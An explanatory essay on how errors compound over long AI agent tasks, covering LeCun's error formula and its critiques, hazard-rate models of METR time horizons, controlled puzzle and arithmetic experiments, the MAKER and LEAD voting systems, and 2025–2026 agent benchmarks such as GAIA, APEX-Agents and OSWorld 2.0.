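With a 1% error rate per token, a 1,000-token answer would be correct about once in 23,000 attempts. Models often write correct answers that long, so either their error rate is far lower or the formula's assumptions are wrong. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes a later version of LeCun's slide, which adds the words "assuming independence of errors".

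The formula also assumes that all steps are equally hard. If they aren't, the chance of success is the product of the separate step accuracies, which is always lower than the formula gives for their average. For example, if nine steps of a ten-step task are certain to succeed and the other has a 50% chance, the average step accuracy is 95%. The formula gives about 60% for that average, but the agent's actual chance of success is 50%.

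Unequal difficulty can also work in the agent's favour if the number of hard steps grows slowly. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only some 5% to 10% of tokens are key decisions, such as a factual claim or a logical connective, and that the error rate on the rest falls towards zero as the text builds up. They replace LeCun's formula with

P(correct) ≈ (1 − *e*_key)^*k* × (1 − *e*_non)^(*n* − *k*)

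where *k* is the number of key tokens, *e*_key their error rate and *e*_non the error rate of the others. If *k* grows with the square root of *n*, a text a hundred times as long has only ten times as many key decisions. If *k* stops growing altogether, because even a book-length argument rests on a limited number of commitments, a longer text is hardly any riskier than a shorter one. Arbuzov and colleagues pieced this together from other people's findings and haven't fitted it to data, so the slow growth of *k* remains a hypothesis. It is also less obviously true of agents, since a longer errand usually does bring more decisions.

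Independence matters because, at the same step accuracy, more runs succeed when the errors are concentrated in a few of them. Suppose an agent misreads its instructions in 1% of runs, gets every step of those runs wrong, and makes no other errors. Its step accuracy is 99%, and it completes 99% of its tasks, however long they are. In general, the chance of a flawless run is the chance of getting the first step right, times the chance of getting the second right after a correct first step, and so on, so accuracy after an error doesn't affect it. But if accuracy falls as the run goes on, even when every earlier step was correct, a figure measured on early steps will overestimate the horizon. Sinha and colleagues assume a constant step accuracy only for illustration, and in their experiments it declined.

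In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose a different mechanism for long, repetitive tasks such as arithmetic. They argue that small errors add up in the model's attention mechanism, which weighs the earlier tokens against one another, and that the model produces a wrong token when the total error crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two parameters, a basic noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens. It closely matched the results of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of tasks, though not all. If they are right, failures on such tasks come from accumulated noise and don't necessarily mean that a model has lost the ability to reason.

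### Repairing mistakes

The assumption that does most to make the formula pessimistic is that mistakes are final. Suppose instead that the agent catches and repairs a share *r* of its errors. Only the remaining errors can ruin the task, so the formula applies with an effective step accuracy of

*p*_eff = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)

With *p* = 0.99 and *r* = 0.9, the agent makes an error on one step in a hundred and repairs nine errors in ten. That leaves one unrepaired error per thousand steps, an effective accuracy of 99.9%. Repair raises the chance of completing a hundred steps from 36.6% to 90.5%, and the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 693. The ability to check its work may therefore help an agent as much as a model that makes a tenth as many errors.

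This calculation overestimates the agent's success because it assumes that repairs take no extra steps and always work. In practice, checking adds steps, and each of them may go wrong. Some errors also can't be repaired, as when the agent in the errand gives up the Thursday appointment and then overlooks the email that would have secured Friday. If a fifth of an agent's errors are like this, it can repair at most 80% of them, and its horizon can grow at most fivefold, to about 350 steps.

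The writer Gwern objected to LeCun in 2023 that models already correct themselves while answering. A model that reasons in writing may write a wrong result and then correct it, so the chance of being wrong can fall as the text gets longer. LeCun's formula excludes this because it assumes that an answer stays wrong once it has gone wrong.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes a model in which a run that goes off track has some chance of recovering at each later step. If a run on track has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, and a run off track has a 10% chance of recovering, the share of runs on track settles at 91%, however long the task. Miranda wants to test whether this model or LeCun's fits better when a program such as a proof checker examines a language model's work, but he has not yet published results. In most real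 tasks, some errors can be repaired and others can't, so success would probably keep falling with length, but more slowly than LeCun's formula predicts.

Not every step has to be correct, either. An agent that opens an irrelevant email and closes it again has made an error but done no harm. If only 50 of 100 steps matter, an agent with 99% accuracy per step succeeds 60.5% of the time. The number of steps that matter depends partly on the grader. If the grader also checks that the agent changed nothing else, some otherwise harmless errors count as failures.

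### Why an MMLU score is not a step accuracy

An exam score can't take the place of *p* in the formula. If it could, a model that scores 90% on MMLU would have a 50% horizon of seven steps, too short for the clinic errand. Sinha and colleagues come close to making this substitution when they observe that horizons lengthen sharply above a step accuracy of about 80%, which leading models now reach on many question-answering benchmarks. They treat those benchmarks as short tasks, which may be fair as an analogy.

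Exam questions differ from the steps of a task. Exam writers choose questions hard enough to distinguish stronger candidates from weaker ones, while most steps in an errand, such as opening a calendar to the right day, are easy. A model that misses one law question in ten won't necessarily open the calendar to the wrong day one time in ten. It may also do worse than it did on the exam at steps that no exam question resembles, such as deciding to read a message thread to the end.

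Step accuracy depends on how finely the harness divides the work, even when it is measured on the task itself. If a command that the agent uses correctly 99% of the time is split into five equally reliable steps, each must succeed 99.8% of the time to give the same result. The horizon, or the number of steps the agent can complete with a 50% chance of success, then rises from 69 to about 350, although the agent is no more capable.

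### Ord's half-life model

One way round this problem is to measure a task's length by the time it takes a person, as the research organisation METR does in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's *time horizon* is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of METR's results. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of human task time. Its success rate then declines like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample, and its 50% time horizon, *T*₅₀, is its half-life:

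P(success on a task of length *t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀)

This is *p*ⁿ with minutes in place of steps. It no longer matters how the task is divided into steps, because an hour's work carries the same risk whether it is one step or forty. This also explains why an agent that can do a day's work by METR's measure can't simply do a day's work twice to complete a two-day task. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

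The model has only one number to estimate per agent, so it makes definite predictions. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a half-life of one hour would reach a 99% success rate only on tasks that take a person 52 seconds or less.

When Ord wrote, the best model in METR's data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a ratio of 0.25, which he considered close enough given the noise. His curve fitted the agents' results about as well as METR's, which has an extra parameter, but it fitted the human results less well. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 6% of the twelve-hour tasks, but they completed over 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or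 that the figures mixed people of different ability.

### What Claude Opus 4.5 shows

Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, fits the half-life model much worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. The table gives METR's figures on its original set of tasks.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by the half-life model | 80% horizon from METR | Ratio of METR's two horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
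| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

By Ord's formula, a model with Opus 4.5's half-life of 4 hours 49 minutes should complete 94% of tasks that take a person 27 minutes. METR's figure is 80%, so Opus 4.5 fails such tasks more than three times as often as the formula predicts.

Some of the gap may be noise, since METR estimates both horizons from a logistic curve fitted to each agent's results, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. But METR's 2025 paper had already found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, while Ord's model predicts three times, so Opus 4.5 is an extreme case of a wider pattern.

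The pattern could arise because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on 40% of tasks and 18 hours on the other 60%, and that this mix is the same at every length. Its failure rate is constant within each task. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is 4 hours 46 minutes and its 80% horizon is 28 minutes, nearly the same as METR's figures for Opus 4.5. The agent fails some short tasks because they are hard, but still completes many long ones because they are easy. Ord had pointed out in a footnote that such a mixture could make a constant failure rate look like a declining one.

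The time a task takes humans may therefore be too crude a measure of its difficulty for a single half-life to describe an agent. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that on some benchmarks human time predicts an agent's success so weakly that a time horizon has no useful meaning.

### Does the risk of failure fall during a task?

Ord withdrew the constant failure rate in February 2026. A new analysis of METR's data had used the Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how machines and patients fail over time:

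P(success on a task of length *t*) = e^(−(*t*/λ)^*k*)

Here λ sets the time scale, and the risk of failure stays constant over time if *k* is 1, falls if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. The estimates of *k* were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, and *k* was significantly below 1 for every agent. Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets. If so, it would do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than its 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

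Opus 4.5 still puzzled Ord. A lower *k* would have explained the gap between its two horizons, but its estimated *k* was similar to that of other agents, perhaps because there was so little data. Ord also warned against relying on either METR's curve or the Weibull curve to estimate horizons at high success rates. The two fit the data about equally well, but the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as that of METR's curve.

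Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that no such curve can show that the risk of failure falls during a task. He proves that if the 80% horizon on METR's kind of curve is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, could have produced exactly that curve. The ratio for Opus 4.5 is 0.09, well within that limit. A risk that rises during each task could also produce the same curve if the tasks differ enough. The figures for Opus 4.5 are therefore evidence against a single constant failure rate for all tasks, but they can't show whether the risk rises, falls or stays constant within any one task.

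Zhao shows that repeated runs of the same task can be used to tell whether the risk of failure changes during the task. If the risk is constant within each task, an agent should succeed in both of two runs of a one-hour task as often as it succeeds in a single run of a two-hour task, because both involve two hours of exposure. This holds even when tasks differ in difficulty, provided the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. Two successes would be less common than that if the risk falls during a task, and more common if it rises.

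In METR's data, double successes tend to be more common. For the five leading models in the original release, Zhao's estimates are evidence against both a constant and a falling risk; in a later release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. He also cites Merlet Echavarría's finding that an agent's 50% horizon becomes only about 2.3 times shorter when it must succeed in all four of four runs, whereas a constant risk would make it four times shorter. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs all succeeded or all failed for 83% of model-task pairs, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if runs were independent. An agent's failures on these tasks seem to depend more on whether it can do the task at all than on bad luck along the way.

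Zhao's method relies on assumptions that METR's data can't verify, including that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. If the time a task takes humans is only a loose guide to its difficulty, the results could look the same even if the risk of failure doesn't rise during a task. He concludes that settling the matter would take experiments that observe the same task at several lengths.

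## What do controlled experiments show about errors over long sequences?

To see how errors build up, researchers need a task they can lengthen without changing anything else. Longer real-world tasks usually add new kinds of steps, so since 2025 several groups have used puzzles and arithmetic to test whether accuracy per step falls as the sequence grows, and what helps when it does.

### A running sum

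Sinha and colleagues chose a task that tests only *execution*, which they distinguish from *planning*. Planning is deciding what steps to take, and execution is carrying them out. Someone booking a flight is planning when she decides to compare times, baggage rules and prices, and executing when she goes through the flights one by one.

The model receives a dictionary in which each of 100 common five-letter words stands for a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn, a program sends it one word, and the model must look up the number, add it to the running total and reply with the new total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the right replies are 88 and then 57. The model needs no outside knowledge because the dictionary stays in its input, and it has nothing to plan because the program chooses the words. In the main runs, the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

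This test covered seven open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma3 families. All except the smallest in each family were almost perfect on the first step, so they would have earned nearly full marks on an exam that tested only that step. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had given at least one wrong total in more than half of the tasks.

Sinha and colleagues found that step accuracy fell as the run went on. Their measure of step accuracy ignores earlier mistakes, so the decline isn't just old errors carried forward. If step accuracy were constant, it would have to be about 95.5% to produce a 50% success rate after 15 turns, which is hard to reconcile with the nearly perfect start.

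The models were almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy fell slowly when they had to keep a running total of numbers given to them directly, and fastest when they also had to look up the numbers. Larger models stayed accurate for longer, although the task required no knowledge that the smaller ones lacked.

### Do earlier errors cause later ones?

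The model's input grows with every turn, and models often do worse with long inputs. The input also accumulates the model's own mistakes, which might make new mistakes more likely, an effect that Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. In an ordinary run, length and mistakes increase together. To separate their effects, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with ones in the same format that contained a chosen share of wrong totals, and then measured accuracy at turn 100. If only length mattered, accuracy would be the same whatever the share of errors.

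The Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even after an error-free history, and their accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 if the history was correct, but they also got worse when it contained errors. Greater size had therefore largely removed the problem of length, at least up to 100 turns, but not the effect of earlier errors, called self-conditioning. A plausible reason for this effect is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a transcript full of mistakes most likely continues with another one.

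Thinking did remove the effect. A *thinking* model writes out its reasoning before each answer, and its developers have trained it with rewards for getting tasks right. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all correct. The rewards may have weakened the models' tendency to continue whatever is in the context. The effect could also have disappeared simply because the program deletes the reasoning from earlier turns and the models' new reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers.

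Other remedies worked less well:

- Gemma3 models still self-conditioned when the history included worked steps for every turn.
- When the prompt told models to recheck the whole sum at every turn, the Gemma3 models improved early on but ran out of room for text sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models often made mistakes in the checking itself.
- Showing a model only the last few turns helped a good deal, but only because the latest total is all it needs from the history. In the clinic errand, the same trick might delete the message about the follow-up meeting.

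### How many steps in one reply?

Sinha and colleagues also sent many words at once to find the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add up no more than six words. Thinking models handled far longer lists. The last column below gives the constant step accuracy that would produce each length, calculated with the horizon formula.

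| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy (2025) | Implied step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 steps | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 steps | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 steps | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 steps | 99.814% |

GPT-5's list is eighteen times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but their implied step accuracies differ by less than 0.2 percentage points.

These results date from September 2025, and developers have released newer models since. The task may also not be really sequential, because a model could in principle add up a whole list in parallel. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of 2 × 2 matrix multiplications, which probably have no such shortcut. The models couldn't multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but they handled much longer chains with it.

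### Apple's puzzles and their critics

A few months earlier, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple had drawn a more pessimistic conclusion from a similar test. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested models on four puzzles that the researchers could make as large as they liked. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023. The models wrote out every move, and a simulator checked each one.

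Thinking models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved the small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy dropped to about zero. Near that size, they also began to write less reasoning, although most were well below their length limit. Giving the models the solution procedure for two of the puzzles, so that they only had to follow it, made hardly any difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

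Lawsen (2025) blamed the collapse on the test in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*, a reply he says Claude Opus mostly wrote. He argued that the test confused reasoning ability with limits on output, included puzzles that have no solution, and treated the length of a solution as a measure of difficulty. He also reported that the same models could write a short program that prints the complete solution, a result Pushkin and Abbé (2026) mention in *LEAD*. Sinha and colleagues interpret the collapse as a failure of execution, because the models follow a correct plan for many moves before they make a mistake.

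Output limits can't fully explain the collapse. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues point out that on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, which takes 255 moves, the first wrong move typically comes at around move 40, long before the model runs out of space. They also removed puzzles of more than twelve disks. Models may still reason less when a puzzle clearly requires a very long answer, which would fit the drop in written reasoning. Randomness in a model's word choice doesn't explain the collapse either. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed with that randomness switched off, and on the Tower of Hanoi it did so one disk earlier.

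The objection about unsolvable puzzles was correct for one of the four puzzles, River Crossing. In it, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is there. A boat for three can't get six pairs across. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs, but noted that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves to solve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed that puzzle while solving nearly every 31-move Tower of Hanoi. This supports Lawsen's point that length is a poor measure of difficulty. The failure also looks like an inability to find a valid plan, which is closer to what the Apple researchers were claiming.

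Execution errors seem to explain the Tower of Hanoi results better, though a constant error rate doesn't fit them. A model that made one error in every 40 moves would solve only about 46% of five-disk puzzles, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. Its error rate per move must therefore have been higher on the larger puzzles, either because they have more disks or because the model had already written so much text.

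### A million moves without an error

Later experiments suggest that the accumulated text caused many of the errors. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) describe MAKER, a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. MAKER used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that isn't trained to reason before answering. When the researchers used a fresh call to the model for each move, the error rate per move stayed roughly constant as they added disks.

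The model relied on a surrounding program that called it separately for every move and gave it only the rules, a strategy that works for any even number of disks, the previous move and the current position. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, and the program passed that position to the next call.

The program also took votes. It asked for the same move again and again until one answer led every other by three votes. Suppose that a single call is right with probability *p* and that there is only one competing wrong answer. The chance that the right answer reaches a lead of *k* votes first is

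P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

The chance of a flawless run is the chance of getting a single move right, raised to the power of the number of moves. With 99% accuracy per call, the model would almost never complete the million moves without voting. Requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes would raise its success rate to 34%, and requiring a lead of four would raise it to 99%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so the total computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the task.

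The formula assumes that errors in repeated calls are independent. They mostly were, but one move needed 18 rounds of voting before an answer won. To reduce such cases, the program discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or wrongly formatted. About one in ten long replies was wrong, compared with roughly one in a thousand shorter ones.

Voting had barely helped in the running-sum experiment. Sinha and colleagues gave every voter the same growing history, so if that history made errors more likely, it would have done so for every vote. MAKER gave its voters only the current position. This may explain why voting helped more in MAKER, although the models and tasks also differed.

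MAKER's run shows that a modest model can complete a very long task when a program tracks the position and catches most errors. It doesn't show that GPT-4.1-mini has a million-step horizon in any ordinary sense. The model also didn't have to discover the strategy, because Meyerson and colleagues deliberately left that out of the test to study execution alone.

### Moves that voting can't fix

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model gets a move right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer otherwise, voting until one answer leads by three picks the right move 23% of the time. Requiring a lead of ten reduces that to 2%. Pushkin and Abbé found moves like this in Checkers Jumping, one of the Apple puzzles. The board is a row with *n* red checkers on the left, *n* blue ones on the right and one empty cell between them. The two colours have to change places,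 which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.

Pushkin and Abbé gave OpenAI's o4-mini the winning strategy and a separate call for each move, as in MAKER. They used the same voting rule but did not discard suspicious replies as MAKER does. o4-mini got most moves right almost every time, but with twelve or more checkers of each colour, it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. It usually chose the right move and then copied the board incorrectly, for example by leaving out one R from a long row of Rs. The next call receives only the faulty board, so the model can't tell that a checker is missing. Pushkin and Abbé call this the *no-recovery bottleneck*. Splitting a task into isolated steps keeps earlier clutter out of each step, but also removes the information a model would need to repair a mistake.

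The paper's own method, LEAD, restores some of that information. For every move, the program first collects several independent answers and accepts the move if they all agree. Otherwise, it has the model write out eight moves in a row, starting from the current position and also from the one before it. The program discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made, then collects votes on the disputed move until one answer leads by three. A model that writes several moves in a row can detect an early mistake when it leads to a contradiction, and it may get a move right from one starting point after getting it wrong from another.

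| Checkers of each colour | Moves needed | o4-mini, one move per call with voting | o4-mini with LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |

With LEAD, o4-mini did better on the 195-move puzzle than on the 168-move one, so its success depended less on the number of moves than on a few difficult ones. Other models had trouble with mostly different moves, which suggests that the difficulty depends on the model as much as on the puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would prevent many of the copying errors, but they haven't tested this.

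The extra reliability requires many more tokens. At 13 checkers of each colour, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per solution with LEAD, compared with 1.5 million with plain voting. GPT-5.2 reached 80% at 17 checkers, or 323 moves, but only after Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of opening answers from 17 to 70, because all 17 were too often the same wrong answer. Each solution then took over 43 million tokens.

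### 196 tool calls in a row

In MAKER and LEAD, a program decides when to call the model and what to show it. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, left more of these decisions to the model. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, compute MD5. This standard procedure turns any text into a code of 32 characters. For a short text, it has 64 rounds, each of which updates four large numbers. An error in any round produces a completely different code, so a model can't get the right one by guessing.

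The model works here as an agent, with tools that do the arithmetic exactly and fixed instructions that list the procedure. It only has to make 196 tool calls in the right order, copy the numbers correctly from one call to the next, and rearrange the four numbers after each round. Every call depends on earlier ones, and the whole history stays in the model's context.

The model produced a code in 34 runs through one hosting company, Fireworks, and 21 of those codes (62%) were correct. Another 71 runs there never produced a code. Counting them as failures would lower the success rate to 20%, but that is probably too harsh because they include some runs that Pai and Xian aborted during development. The two rates correspond to step accuracies of about 99.8% and 99.2% under the basic formula. The same model got no code right in 73 runs through a second company, Groq.

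The tools never made an error. In failed runs, the model had usually mixed up the four numbers while swapping them, or had skipped or repeated a call. In seven long runs it jumped from round 39 to round 48, which never happened in a successful run. An agent's errors can evidently cluster at particular places even when every round follows the same pattern.

The most important piece of outside structure was a harness setting that returned the model's earlier reasoning to it at each turn. Without it, runs collapsed, usually within the first 12 to 24 calls. Putting the same text into the model's visible messages didn't help. In the running-sum experiment, the Qwen3 thinking models did well even though the program had deleted their earlier reasoning, but each visible reply in that task contained everything the next one needed. The results may also differ because gpt-oss-120b was trained to rely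 on having its reasoning in the place where the setting put it.

In a second version, Pai and Xian replaced the exact tools with further calls to gpt-oss-120b, each of which took a majority vote among three answers. They report that this setup could also compute the code, but the success counts above come from runs with exact tools. When the second version failed, it was usually because the model in charge had again lost track of the numbers, not because the voters had made arithmetic errors.

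### What synthetic tasks leave out

The researchers fixed the goal in advance in all of these experiments, and the procedure in most of them. An agent on a real errand has to work out much of this itself, and there may be more than one good way to proceed. In the clinic errand, the agent could reasonably ask the user whether she would rather move the meeting, but a grader that compared its actions with one correct sequence would mark that question as an error. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that on more complex tasks a model might depart from the plan it receives and still be right, and that their measure gives no credit for correcting a mistake later.

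They describe progress on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. "Necessary" seems too strong, since an agent with a calculator never has to keep a running sum itself. But it still has to make the right calls in the right order with the right numbers, and gpt-oss-120b failed at that.

It is also unclear how many real tasks can be divided as finely as the Tower of Hanoi. Meyerson and colleagues call this the central open question for their method. Their program counts votes by checking whether answers match exactly, which works when the answer is a disk and a peg but not when it is a paragraph of a report. They have tried letting models divide up a task themselves, with promising first results, but so far only for multiplying large numbers.

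Some evidence suggests that self-conditioning also occurs outside the laboratory. Sinha and colleagues searched annotated failures from three agent benchmarks for runs in which the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. They found behavior like this in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop, which simulates online shopping, and 48% on ALFWorld, which simulates household chores in text. In one shopping run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results until it had no chance of success. It may have done so because its context was full of its own failed searches or because it had no better strategy, and the transcript alone isn't enough to tell which.

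## How do models with high exam scores do on long realistic tasks?

Tests built on realistic work require the agent to figure out much more for itself than the puzzles did. It gets an instruction like one a colleague might send, along with a mailbox, some software and perhaps a few hundred files. When a test of this kind is new, models that excel at exams have usually failed most of its tasks, but later models have improved quickly.

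### GAIA and TheAgentCompany

GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in 2023. That November, researchers from Meta, Hugging Face and elsewhere published GAIA, a set of 466 questions that require looking things up, reading files and combining the results. While exam writers had been making their questions harder for people, the GAIA researchers chose questions that are easy for a patient person but take several steps. People answered 92% of them correctly, compared with about 15% for GPT-4 with tools.

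Later models have closed most of that gap. In late 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered about three-quarters of GAIA's public questions on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Princeton researchers run.

GAIA questions end in a short answer, whereas TheAgentCompany, from December 2024, grades finished work. *ShellBench* (2026) describes it as a simulated software company with 175 tasks scored by weighted checkpoints. The best agent at launch used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fully completed 24% of the tasks. In a 2025 revision of TheAgentCompany paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 30%. Progress was faster on WebArena, where agents run errands on copies of everyday websites. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reports that the best reported WebArena score rose from about 14% to 61.7% in roughly eighteen months, while people score about 78%.

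### Five tests from 2026

Mercor, a marketplace for expert labour, had bankers, consultants and lawyers act out 33 client projects for five to ten days each. They sent emails, did research and wrote reports, leaving an average of 166 files per project. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) turned these projects into 480 tasks. One task is to calculate a company's price–earnings ratio, using the share price from a valuation model in one file and the earnings from another. Experts who had not worked on the tasks completed 96 of them from scratch, taking an average of 1.37 hours per task. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion for the task, about four on average. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash scored highest of eight models, at 24.0%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 23.0%. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) notes that the public leaderboard now uses maximal reasoning and a newer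 version of the tools, so its newer scores are hard to compare with these.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), by a group led from the University of California, Berkeley, covers many more occupations. The group asked specialists in 55 fields for projects that had taken them days or weeks. The tasks include laying out a circuit board and estimating patients' survival from public cancer data. Most of the 1,490 task instances stay private so that developers can't train on them. On the 152 public ones in June 2026, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness scored highest, at 24.0%. It scored between 19.1% and 23.0% in four other harnesses. On the 38 hardest tasks, the main combinations of model and harness averaged below 1%, and the best scored 2.6%, or one task out of 38.

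AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the AI model comparison company Artificial Analysis, focuses on the disorganized paperwork around a job. It has 91 tasks from four business projects, with nearly 2,000 source files that contain more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, some of which contradict one another. According to the company's *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), Claude Fable 5 passed the largest share of the checks but passed every check on only 3% of the tasks (about three). On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50%.

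OSWorld 2.0 tests whether an agent can operate an ordinary desktop computer from screenshots. In one of the 108 tasks, the agent has to file a travel expense claim on an old-fashioned web portal. It must follow a rules guide, match receipts in the mailbox with charges at the bank, find the employee's details in an earlier claim, and respond to an email that arrives while it is working. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, puts the median task at about 1.6 hours for a skilled person. Each task has 27 checkpoints on average, and the agent must satisfy all of them to complete it. In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks, at about $72 per task.

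SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm, released the newest test, GDPx, on 2 November 2026. Under30CEO, a business website, reports that GDPx covers eleven fields and normally allows eight hours per task. In the finance example, the agent must search about 2,000 files on the purchase of a snack company. Claude Opus 5.5 did best overall with 12%, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. These figures are second-hand and the test is very new, so they deserve less weight than those from the other tests.

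| Benchmark | Tasks | What a pass requires | Best at launch | Later best | Exam score of a tested model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 466 questions | The right short answer | About 15% (GPT-4 with tools, 2023) | About 75% (Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025) | GPT-4: 86.4% on MMLU |
| TheAgentCompany | 175 | Every checkpoint | 24% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024) | 30% (Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025) | – |
| APEX-Agents | 480 | Every criterion, about four per task | 24.0% (Gemini 3 Flash, January 2026) | Settings have changed | – |
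| Agents' Last Exam | 152 public, now 122 | Full marks, mostly from an automatic check | 24.0% (GPT-5.5, June 2026) | 45.9% on the changed task set (Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026) | GPT-6 Astra, 42.6% on the changed set: 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 |
| AA-Briefcase | 91 | Every check | 3% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) | Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads, but on a relative rating | – |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 108 | Every checkpoint, about 27 per task | 20.6% (Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026) | 44.3% (Claude Opus 5) | – |
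| GDPx | Eleven fields | Success on a single attempt, averaged over three | 12% (Claude Opus 5.5, November 2026) | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra, a recent model, scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems with known answers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The same model passed 42.6% of the professional tasks in the current version of Agents' Last Exam, according to *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard by Snorkel AI, one of the benchmark's funders. The two percentages aren't on a common scale, since the makers of either test could have chosen easier or harder problems. Still, a model can evidently solve nearly all the problems on a very hard exam while failing more than half of a set of professional tasks.

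### How the agents fail

Many failures begin when the agent doesn't find information it needs, but searching is not the main difficulty for stronger models. Artificial Analysis reports that weaker models on AA-Briefcase tend to miss relevant files, or to hand in something unusable or nothing at all. Stronger models usually produce a usable document that leaves out some requirement, often one hidden in the source files. Artificial Analysis found that the stronger models passed about 55% of checks when the prompt contained everything necessary, and about 40% when a check depended on five or more files. They therefore did worse when they had to search, but they failed nearly half of the checks even when they had nothing to look for.

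Agents also have trouble when sources disagree or the facts change. In an OSWorld 2.0 task about purchase orders, new instructions arrive by chat while the agent is doing other work. One message replaces a rule the agent has already seen, and a later one changes the budget. Agents kept following the first version they had read. An exam question can contain a contradiction, but it can't change after the model has begun to answer.

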